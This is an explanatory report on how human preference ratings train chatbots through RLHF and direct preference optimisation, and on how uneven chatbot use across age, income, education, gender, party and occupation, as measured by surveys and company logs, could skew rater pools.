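# Who Uses Chatbots, and What Uneven Use Does to the Preference Data That Trains Them

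## How people's ratings become training data

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their makers train them first on a huge body of text and then, among other things, on human judgements. People compare answers and mark the one they like better, and the training makes answers of that sort more common. Ordinary users are one possible source of those judgements, and young people use chatbots a good deal more than old people do, as do the well-off compared with the poor.

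Suppose that people under 35 supply four-fifths of a chatbot's ratings and like short, blunt answers, while people over 65 like longer ones with the reasons spelled out. The usual training method would not prevent the chatbot from becoming short and blunt with everyone. But this example depends on two assumptions that need evidence: that the heaviest users also supply the ratings, and that the two age groups really do want different answers. This section follows a rating from the moment someone gives it to the moment it changes a model, to show where each assumption enters.

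### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at guessing the next word in web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

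The classic method for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts, and this was enough to get it to answer instead of rambling.

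The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields one record of which answer was preferred for that prompt, so a ranking of four yields six records and a ranking of nine yields 36. These records are preference data, and anyone whose judgement goes into them is a rater, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user clicking a button. Comparison is practical because most people find it far easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

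The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of what people might ask, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers the raters would probably like more. In the last step, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

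In that last step, the reward model scores answers in place of the human raters, on prompts they never saw. A small number of people can therefore have a large effect. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What survives of a rating

Most reward models rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, when their rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$:

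$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If answer 1's reward is higher by 1.1, the probability is about 75%, whether the rewards are 1.1 and 0 or 11.1 and 10.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one, and 75 choose the short one. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it, and training adjusts the rewards to minimise the average penalty. If the two rewards are equal, the average penalty is 0.69. It falls to its minimum, 0.56, when the short answer's reward is higher by 1.1, the logarithm of 75/25. At a difference of 2 it rises to 0.63, because the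 model then overestimates the probability that a rater will choose the short answer, and the 25 choices of the long answer incur large penalties.

So the fitted difference is a single number that reflects the share of raters on each side, but not who they were. It would be 1.1 whether all 75 raters on one side were under 35 and all 25 on the other were over 65, or the split had nothing to do with age. A standard reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input, with no information about the rater.

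To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each, so a split of 75 to 25 would show up only across many similar pairs. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreement surely came from both carelessness and real differences in taste, which the training procedure handles in the same way.

The reinforcement learning step can then widen the majority's lead. Developers do not let the chatbot chase reward without limit, since it would drift into odd text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and a number $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which the tuned model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

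$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take the short and the long answer again, and let the starting model give each of them equally often. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives the short one three times as often as the long one, just as the raters chose. With $\beta = 0.25$ the reward difference counts four times over, and the ratio becomes $3^4$, or 81 to 1. A quarter of the raters wanted the long answer, and it has all but disappeared. Actual training only approximates this solution, and developers set $\beta$ with other aims in mind. Still, a minority taste has no guarantee of a proportional share of the answers. (How far the result moves when the minority is a distinct group, and the pool holds too few of its members, is a calculation for a later section.)

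### Training without a reward model, or without human raters

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as a reference. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so a lopsided set of raters affects the outcome in the same way.

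AI feedback replaces human raters with a model. In the version developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and those picks become preference data. *Constitutional AI* used this method only for harmlessness and kept human ratings for helpfulness. The people who write the principles now matter more and the raters less, but raters still have some influence because the helpful assistant used to start the process had learned from human ratings.

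Companies have a strong financial reason to use comparisons made by models instead of people. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. The proportion of each used to train today's leading chatbots is not public.

A third source of reward does not depend on raters' preferences. A program can often check whether the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code is correct, and a growing part of training relies on such checks. Preference data are used instead for tone and format, and for the many requests that have no answer key. If a skewed set of raters affects a chatbot, the effect should show up mostly in these areas and much less in its ability to do algebra.

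### Population, user base and rater pool

Young people may use chatbots more than others do without supplying more of the training data, because a chatbot's users and the people whose ratings train it need not be the same. The population is everyone the chatbot might serve or affect, such as all adults in a country. The user base is the part of the population that uses a given chatbot. The rater pool is the people whose judgements enter a given dataset. A skew is a difference between a group's share of the user base or rater pool and its share of the population.

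Survey researchers have long worked with the same gaps. Coverage error arises when the list they sample from leaves out part of the population, and non-response error when some of the people they approach do not reply. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from asking only some people. The paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting biased samples, notes that a larger sample shrinks sampling error. A larger sample does not remove coverage error. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in data from online platforms, points out that coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample. More clicks from the same users would add no information about the people who never open the program.

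The gaps can compound, as in this invented example. Suppose 30 of 100 adults are over 65. Ten of those 30 use a chatbot, as do 50 of the 70 younger people, so older people make up 17% of users. One of the ten older users and ten of the 50 younger ones sometimes click a rating button, so older people make up 9% of raters. If each younger rater clicks three times as often as the older one, older people provide 3% of the preference data.

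A company can also ignore the clicks and pay 100 raters in the proportions of the population, 30 older and 70 younger, so that the rater pool has no age skew however young the user base is. Or it can hire a pool whose skew has nothing to do with who uses the product, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, but the ratings came from contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who had to guess what the customer had meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to a particular set of contractors working under instructions from a particular set of researchers, and they did not present either group as the right source of preferences. The customers still had some influence, because their prompts determined which requests the model was trained on. A non-adopter, a person who never or almost never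 uses chatbots, had no such influence unless a contractor happened to think of a request that person would have made.

So a skew in use is only a reason to examine the rater pool. Examining it is harder than it should be. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) observe in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that rater pools are typically convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, and that public preference datasets rarely record much about the raters.

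Whether a skewed pool of raters is a fault depends on their role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use raters in different roles and seldom make clear which one they intend. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They should then decide as the designers would, and the pool's age mix matters only if it keeps them from doing so. Raters may instead provide evidence, and the right raters then depend on the question. Checking whether a medical answer is true requires expertise, while finding out what the public considers offensive requires people who resemble the public or know its views well. Or raters may have some authority of their own, like a small legislature, in which case Coyne holds that random or representative selection makes their decisions legitimate.

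In its early work, OpenAI leaned towards the first of these roles, because it chose contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers on a test task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls this a clear selection effect. A table of the contractors' ages and nationalities would not reveal it.

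Some early evidence suggests that reward models learn preferences shared beyond the raters who trained them. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters only slightly less often, at 69.6%. But all five groups came from the same screened team, so the test is mainly evidence about whether individual quirks carry over, and hardly any evidence about whether retired people and students want different things.

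In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven openly available reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with how different groups of respondents had answered. Across the seven models, the scores consistently matched some groups' answers more closely than others'. The match was best for people from the American South and people with less formal education, who are not the groups that use chatbots most. The test doesn't show where the match came from, since a reward model starts as a language model and may carry over opinions from its pretraining text. But the result does show that it is risky to infer a reward model's leanings from who uses chatbots.

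## Measuring who uses chatbots by age, income, education and gender

About half of American adults use chatbots, and the young, the well-off and the highly educated use them most. The size of the measured gaps depends on whether one counts users or how much they use chatbots. A count of users treats someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a year the same as a programmer who keeps it open all day, but the programmer has far more chances to click a rating button.

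### What to count

Surveys and company reports mainly use four measures: whether a person ever uses a chatbot, whether they used one in the past week, whether they use one daily, and their group's share of all messages. Past-week use excludes most people who tried a chatbot and lost interest, and daily use includes only people with a habit. Share of messages measures activity rather than people, so a few heavy users can dominate it. It also comes closest to showing who could click to rate answers, since users can rate only the answers they receive.

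In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults several of these questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots, 34% use them at least several times a week, 24% at least once a day, and 16% at least several times a day.

Question wording can affect survey results as much as the frequency of use being measured. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that 65% of adults used an "AI platform" in the past week in May 2026. That is higher than the share who ever used chatbots in Gottfried and colleagues' February survey, and three months of growth is unlikely to explain so large a difference. One likely cause is that SSRS, a polling firm, tracks named platforms, including Gemini and Meta AI, which Google and Meta also build into search and social apps. People may count those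 without thinking of themselves as chatbot users. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, more than the share who said they used chatbots.

### Surveys and company logs

Surveys can reach people who never use a chatbot, and can collect data on income and schooling. Their weak points are respondents' memory, question wording and, above all, who agrees to answer. Opt-in panels consist of volunteers who signed up online to take surveys, often for small payments. These volunteers are comfortable online, so they are probably more likely than other people to have tried a chatbot. Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, but it does not necessarily fix this problem. Suppose half of the 70-year-olds who join online panels use chatbots, compared with a fifth of all 70-year-olds. If a panel has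 half as many 70-year-olds as it should, counting each of them twice corrects their share of the sample, but the estimate of how many 70-year-olds use chatbots is still half.

A probability panel instead recruits people at random. Gottfried and colleagues used a panel that Pew recruits by post from a list of addresses covering an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The adult with the next birthday in each household gets the invitation, and people who don't take surveys online can answer by telephone. Pew then weights the answers to match known totals for age, education and other traits, including how often people use the internet, which is especially useful for measuring chatbot use.

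Only 12% of the people selected at random answered the recruitment survey, and the cumulative response rate was 3% after accounting for refusals, dropouts and people who skipped this questionnaire. If people who dislike both surveys and chatbots are missing, the 49% estimate is too high. An opt-in panel has the same problem, and it recruits people without random selection.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar panel, run by the polling company Ipsos. In its March 2026 wave half of adults reported using AI services, according to Ipsos. The newest wave questioned 2,015 adults on 9–11 October. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes two precautions that apply to any poll of this kind. The list of services includes an invented one, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it. Epoch AI also computes its margins of error from the effective sample size, the number of equally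 weighted respondents who would give the same precision. If the $n$ respondents have weights $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

If 1,000 people count one and a half times each and another 1,000 count half, the 2,000 interviews are worth only 1,600.

Company logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory, but they contain much less information about who those people are. OpenAI's first large release came in September 2025, when *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, traced the product's use from its launch to July 2025. The company now updates the figures under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) takes age from what users declare on their accounts. OpenAI does not collect gender, so it sorts first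 names into typically masculine and typically feminine ones and drops the rest. The name lists include the US Social Security Administration's ranking of baby names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) rightly treats the result as a guide to broad trends rather than an accurate measurement.

The logs also exclude minors, business accounts, deleted conversations and users who have refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, according to the company's *Download data and methodology*. Business accounts are a large omission, since a third of the people who use AI for work told Ipsos in March that they had a service from their employer. Because the logs exclude users who refused training, they may describe the people whose messages OpenAI can train on better than they describe its whole user base.

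### Age, income and education

The table gives the share of American adults in each group who told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots. The last column divides each group's rate by the overall rate of 49%, which gives the group's share of users relative to its share of adults. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Group | Use chatbots | Share of users relative to share of adults |
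|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 1.00 |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 1.35 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 1.24 |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 0.86 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 0.47 |
| Lower income | 41% | 0.84 |
| Middle income | 49% | 1.00 |
| Upper income | 66% | 1.35 |
| Men | 50% | 1.02 |
| Women | 47% | 0.96 |
| White | 46% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 49% | 1.00 |
| Black | 49% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 70% | 1.43 |

The age skew is due more to having too few old people than too many young ones. If a company drew raters at random from American chatbot users, people over 65 would have less than half their proper share, while people under 30 would have about a third more than theirs. Upper-income adults, whose families earn more than about $155,600 for a household of three, would also be over-represented by about a third. The figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers, but their lead remains after the researchers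 account for gender, age, income and education.

Adults under 30 use chatbots heavily but are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than any older group. Among them, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 14% expect it to help.

The best evidence on education comes from the US Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. In June 2025 the bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months, and 57% said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that this share was 30% among people who had not finished high school, 46% among those with a high school diploma, 56% among those with some college and 75% among those with a bachelor's degree. The share rose with income, from 40% in households earning under $25,000 to 77% in those earning $150,000 or more.

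Because this survey asked about household use, it is a poor guide to how use varies by age. Adults aged 40 to 54 reported slightly more use than those aged 25 to 39 (65% versus 63%), perhaps because parents can answer yes if their teenager does homework with ChatGPT. The household wording affects the income figures less, since a household shares its income.

People with degrees also tend to earn more and work from home more often, so the raw education gap reflects more than education. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, try to separate these factors using the same Census data on 7,209 adults. Use was 71% among people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and 42% among people with no college, a gap of 29 points. The gap shrank by about half, to roughly 15 points, when Ford and Ford compared people of similar age, income, sex, race, place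 and teleworking habits. Among households that had already used AI, education and age predicted how many different uses they reported, but income predicted very little, so income seems to matter mainly for whether people start using AI.

Education gaps in AI use at work compound in a similar way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a March 2026 wave of the survey, which asked about 11 tasks. In that wave, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among workers who had used AI for any of the tasks, 75% of the more educated group and 59% of the less educated group had done so in the past week. Part of these gaps surely reflects the jobs graduates do.

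### Men and women

The gender gap depends on how use is measured. Men and women differ by three percentage points on ever having used a chatbot, which is within the survey's margin of error. But 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Questions about "AI" instead of "chatbots" also produce wider gaps between men and women. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on the research organisation's AmeriSpeak probability panel, found that 55% of men and 43% of women said they used AI for personal purposes in April 2025, rising to 67% and 58% by November. Men may be quicker to call a piece of software AI, but this is a guess based on Gottfried and colleagues' finding that 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI.

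The gender gap among ChatGPT users appears to have closed. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had masculine names, according to the Harvard Gazette. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, 37% had feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did by July 2025.

| Measure | Men | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot, February 2026 | 50% | 47% | Gottfried and colleagues |
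| Use a chatbot daily, February 2026 | 27% | 20% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI for personal purposes, November 2025 | 67% | 58% | NORC |
| Household used AI in past two months, June 2025 | 62% | 52% | USAFacts |
| Used AI every day last week, among people who use AI at work, March 2026 | 30% | 17% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Share of ChatGPT users with classifiable names, July 2025 | 48% | 52% | OpenAI |

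These results can all be true because the last row covers one product worldwide, excluding business accounts, while the others cover many products in the United States. The widest gap is in daily use at work, much of which OpenAI's consumer logs would miss. Inferring gender from names also adds uncertainty. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that its country breakdown omits countries where at least half of active users have names OpenAI cannot classify. It also reports that users with feminine names now account for most use worldwide, though masculine names still dominate in some countries.

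### Differences between brands

A company collects clicks from its own customers, so the mix of people on each chatbot matters more than the mix across all of them. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of American adults said they use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Fewer use xAI's Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%), which offers conversations with invented characters.

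Men and women use ChatGPT at equal rates, but men are much more likely to use Copilot (22% against 13%) and also more likely to use Gemini, Grok and Claude. Two companies that both trained on their users' clicks could therefore start with different mixes of men and women. ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in every age group, though 57% of adults under 50 use it compared with 28% of those over 50. Gemini is a clear second among younger adults, while older adults use Gemini and Copilot about equally. Estimates for the smaller brands are imprecise because Pew asked only half its sample about each chatbot other than ChatGPT. The Claude estimate is based on about 150 users, too few to divide finely by age or income.

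Counting messages instead of people makes the age skew look far larger. The Harvard Gazette reported that, as of July 2025, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages from users who had stated their age. People aged 18 to 29 make up about 19% of adults in the weighted Census sample that Ford and Ford used, and at Pew's rates of use they would make up about a quarter of American chatbot users. Heavier use by each young person must explain some of the difference. But the logs are also global, many countries have younger populations than the United States, and users who state their age may differ from those who don't. The "nearly half" figure therefore doesn't measure the share of young people among American users or among raters.

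### Which gaps are closing

Chatbot use has spread quickly. In August 2024, 33% of American adults said they had used a chatbot, 16 points below the 2026 figure. But in 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard of them, while in 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. A person who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have said yes to the old question and might well say no to the new one, so the new wording probably hides some growth. Asking everyone slightly inflates it. Neither change is likely to account for a 16-point rise, though either could distort a comparison when the difference is only two or three points.

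The gender gap in ever using chatbots narrowed from 11 percentage points in 2024 to about three. Most of the gap between people under 30 and those in their thirties and forties also closed, as use in the older group rose steeply. Over the past year, ChatGPT use grew in every age group except the youngest adults, whose use was already high.

OpenAI's logs also show older users gaining, although users under 35 still sent the most messages in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the gain for people over 35 at 5% in a year, apparently meaning percentage points, the unit in its country charts. Their share may keep rising for a while even without new sign-ups, because people send more messages as they get used to ChatGPT. OpenAI found that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after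 joining than at the start.

People over 65 still use chatbots much less than everyone else, and men are still much more likely than women to use them daily. Use also differs widely by income and education, but it is harder to tell whether those gaps are changing, because the Census Bureau asked about households in 2025 and about workers in 2026. Epoch AI's October survey is the first in a monthly series that repeats the same core questions, which should make changes easier to follow.

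### Why people abstain

Gottfried and colleagues asked non-adopters about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, 54% worried about how companies would use their personal information, and 45% did not trust the answers to be accurate. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%.

Lack of awareness is a bigger reason for non-use among older and lower-income adults. Three in ten people over 65 had heard nothing about chatbots, as had 20% of lower-income adults, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. Still, 77% of people over 65 don't use chatbots, so even if everyone who had heard nothing is among them, about six in ten older non-users have heard of chatbots.

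In the Census data, 32% of non-users who gave a clear answer had actively opted out of AI. Ford and Ford found that women were more likely than men to have opted out, while age and income made little difference. Opting out therefore explains little of why older and poorer people use chatbots less.

Two-thirds of American adults who don't use chatbots told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, and 20% said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of that 20% started and no current user stopped, about 59% of American adults would be using chatbots by early 2027.

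## Separating party from occupation in chatbot use

Age, income and education all predict who uses chatbots in the United States, but surveys seem to disagree about whether party does. In February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses a Gallup panel of workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week in the first quarter of 2026.

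Both results can be right, because the two surveys asked different people about different things.

### What the two surveys counted

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew asked adults of all ages whether they ever use a chatbot for any purpose. Gallup asked employees how often they use AI in their jobs, and Bloom and Makridis kept only the employees aged 25 to 65. An electrician who asks ChatGPT for recipes but never uses AI at work counts as a user in Pew's figures and not in Gallup's. A retired teacher who asks it for recipes is missing from Gallup's figures.

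"AI" is also a broader term than "chatbot". Gallup tells respondents that AI means a computer doing or improving a task that a person would normally do, which, read strictly, could include a spam filter. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reports that more than six in ten of Gallup's workplace AI users said they used chatbots or virtual assistants, which means many did not. The difference shows up in two surveys from February 2026. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that half of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, while 38% of employed adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots for work.

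Differences in how often Democrats and Republicans use chatbots probably don't explain the rest, though frequency is the main difference between men and women. In Gallup's data for 2024 and 2025, 23% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans used AI often at work, while 45% and 35% used it at least a few times a year. The second gap is wider, so Democrats also lead among occasional users, at least on the job. The two sets of figures suggest a likelier explanation, that using AI at work depends heavily on the work, while anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for a recipe.

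Pew's sample also can't rule out a small partisan gap. If about 2,400 respondents fell on each side, a true Democratic lead of three or four points could easily have shown up as one point.

### What happens to the gap under controls

Gallup recruits its panel at random, by telephone and by post. The first version of the paper by Bloom and Makridis uses 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers, collected in four rounds between spring 2024 and the end of 2025.

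Bloom and Makridis assigned each independent to the party that person had most recently named in an earlier survey round. They dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent, which removed 19,333 of 60,062 responses. Pew instead counts independents with the party they lean towards, so its Republican figure includes lifelong independents who lean Republican, whom Bloom and Makridis leave out. The rule doesn't seem to distort the comparison much. When Bloom and Makridis kept independents as a separate group, 26.3% of them used AI often at the end of 2025, compared with 22.2% of Republicans and 27.6% of Democrats.

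A bigger worry is that 59% of the sample counts as Democratic even after weighting, because Gallup weights by traits such as age and education but not by party. An excess of Democrats does not by itself bias the gap, but it could mean that the Republicans who join such a panel are not typical of Republican workers.

The raw gap appears in every round:

| Quarter | Democrats using AI often at work | Republicans | Gap in points | Ratio |
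|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 13.2% | 9.6% | 3.6 | 1.38 |
| Q2 2025 | 21.4% | 15.5% | 5.9 | 1.38 |
| Q3 2025 | 24.3% | 19.8% | 4.5 | 1.23 |
| Q4 2025 | 27.8% | 22.5% | 5.3 | 1.24 |
| Q1 2026 | 30.1% | 25.0% | 5.1 | 1.20 |

The gap between the parties widened in percentage points over 2024 and 2025, as Bloom and Makridis say. But the ratio of the parties' usage rates fell, and that ratio determines each party's share of users.

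Such a gap can arise even if party has no effect on AI use. In a hypothetical group of 100 Democratic and 100 Republican workers, 60 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans have degrees, and 40% of graduates and 20% of everyone else use AI often, whatever their party. Then 32 Democrats use it often (24 graduates and 8 others), compared with 26 Republicans (12 and 14). The six-point gap disappears when we compare graduates with graduates. A regression makes this kind of comparison for many traits at once, and the traits it holds constant are called controls.

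| Held constant, besides the quarter | Democratic lead in frequent use, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Age, sex, race, children and marriage | 4.1 |
| Education | 0.8 |
| Broad occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

Education does most of the work, and one can check this by hand. In the sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree, while 23% and 30% had some college. In the regression, a degree raises the chance of frequent use by 16.2 points and some college raises it by 5.3, compared with no college at all. Education therefore predicts a Democratic lead of

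$$0.27 \times 16.2 - 0.07 \times 5.3 \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

That leaves 0.8 of the original 4.8, too little to distinguish from chance.

Jobs are probably part of the reason education matters. Bloom and Makridis scored each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could do in half the time or less, with half credit for tasks that would also need extra software. Democrats worked in occupations that scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. Holding education, industry and demographic traits constant reduced the difference to 0.03.

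In the last row, which compares workers with similar backgrounds and broadly similar jobs, Democrats are about two points *less* likely to use AI often. This reversal deserves less confidence than the disappearance of the party gap. The estimate is statistically significant, but it rests on only 27,011 responses, because many respondents lacked a job or industry code, and the occupational groups are wide. The revised paper, which adds the 2026 data, reports the same pattern.

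If politics influences careers, controlling for education and occupation removes part of party's own effect. For example, some conservatives may avoid universities or public-sector jobs because they expect to dislike their colleagues. The regression shows that party predicts little once a worker's education is known, but it can't show how people of each party came to have the education and jobs they have. Brookings, a think tank, interprets the politics of AI much as Bloom and Makridis do, as a by-product of where people work. But its map of AI exposure by county is built from local job mixes, so it isn't an independent test of whether party matters within a job.

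### Why an explained gap still reaches the raters

Even if education explains the party gap, the gap still affects the makeup of a rater pool. If a company drew its raters from the 58 frequent users in the invented example, 55% would be Democrats. If Democrats and Republicans wanted different answers to a question about gun control, the reward model would learn from more Democratic judgements than Republican ones.

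The real figures imply a skew of about the same size. If each party had the same number of workers, the early 2026 figures would put Democrats at 54.6% of frequent AI users at work. Pew's figures for all adults would put them at 50.5% of chatbot users. Both skews are much smaller than the age skew, which leaves people over 65 with less than half their proportional share.

The explanation for the gap affects how to correct it. In the invented example, graduates are 62% of frequent users but 45% of workers. Reducing the weight of graduates' ratings to 45% of the total would bring the Democratic share to exactly 50% without anyone asking about party. Balancing the parties directly would be a poorer fix because graduates would still be overrepresented within each party. They make up three-quarters of the pool's Democrats, compared with 60% of all Democratic workers, and 46% of its Republicans,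 compared with 30% of all Republican workers.

Democrats and Republicans may also ask chatbots for different things. Among people who used AI at work, Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats more often used it to generate ideas (49.7% against 41.7%) and to consolidate information (51.2% against 43.8%). Republicans more often used it to deal with customers (22.1% against 14.5%) and to make predictions (14.5% against 8.7%). These are raw differences, and jobs may well explain them too. But the differences would affect which prompts a company collects, even if members of both parties rated the same answers alike.

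### Occupation, industry and rank

AI use differs much more between jobs than between parties, as we would expect if jobs drive much of the party gap. In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI daily, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries.

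Technology workers' share of daily workplace users is about 2.8 times their share of all employees. The corresponding ratio for Democrats among frequent users is 1.09, assuming equal numbers in each party. If a chatbot learns from heavy users at work, the overrepresentation of technology workers is probably a bigger concern than the imbalance between parties.

Frequent AI use is most common in desk jobs. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports that at the end of 2025, 40% of workers in jobs that people could reasonably do from home used AI frequently, compared with 17% of other workers. In retail, 67% of employees used it less than a few times a year or never.

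Frequent AI use also rises with rank. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that 51% of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who managed nobody. Access to the tools explains part of this gap. In organisations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders and 46% of employees without managerial duties were frequent users, according to Gallup's February figures in Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace*. Leaders in those organisations were about 1.5 times as likely as these employees to use AI frequently, compared with nearly twice as likely in the second-quarter figures.

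People often use AI at work for tasks where taste matters. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the most common uses in spring 2026 were writing and editing, which 51% of workplace AI users mentioned, and search or research, which 49% mentioned. Only 16% mentioned help with coding, where automatic checks can replace ratings.

Occupation still leaves much of the difference in chatbot use unexplained. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about their occupations and tasks for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI. So even a pool with the right number of accountants could have too few who avoid generative AI.

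### Evidence from Danish registers

Researchers in Denmark can link survey answers to government records, which allows a closer look at who adopts ChatGPT within an occupation. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) worked with the national statistics office to invite 100,000 people in 11 occupations where ChatGPT looked useful to take a survey. About 18,000 completed it between November 2023 and January 2024. Data on their earnings, wealth and work history came from the records, not from memory. Humlum and Vestergaard also randomly varied the incentives for taking part to check whether reluctant respondents differed from keen ones, and their findings held up under this check.

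Overall, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. But large gaps remained within occupations. Women were 16 points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it, and still 12 points less likely when Humlum and Vestergaard compared people with similar tasks, earnings and experience in the same workplace. Use fell by seven points with each additional ten years of age. Users had also earned slightly more than their peers in 2022, before they could have gained much from ChatGPT.

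Party differences in American chatbot use largely disappear among people with similar education, while the Danish gender gap remains under a much stricter comparison. So weighting a Danish rater pool by occupation would still leave too few women from each occupation. The Danish surveys don't cover party and can't confirm the American result, but they do show that controls don't always remove a gap.

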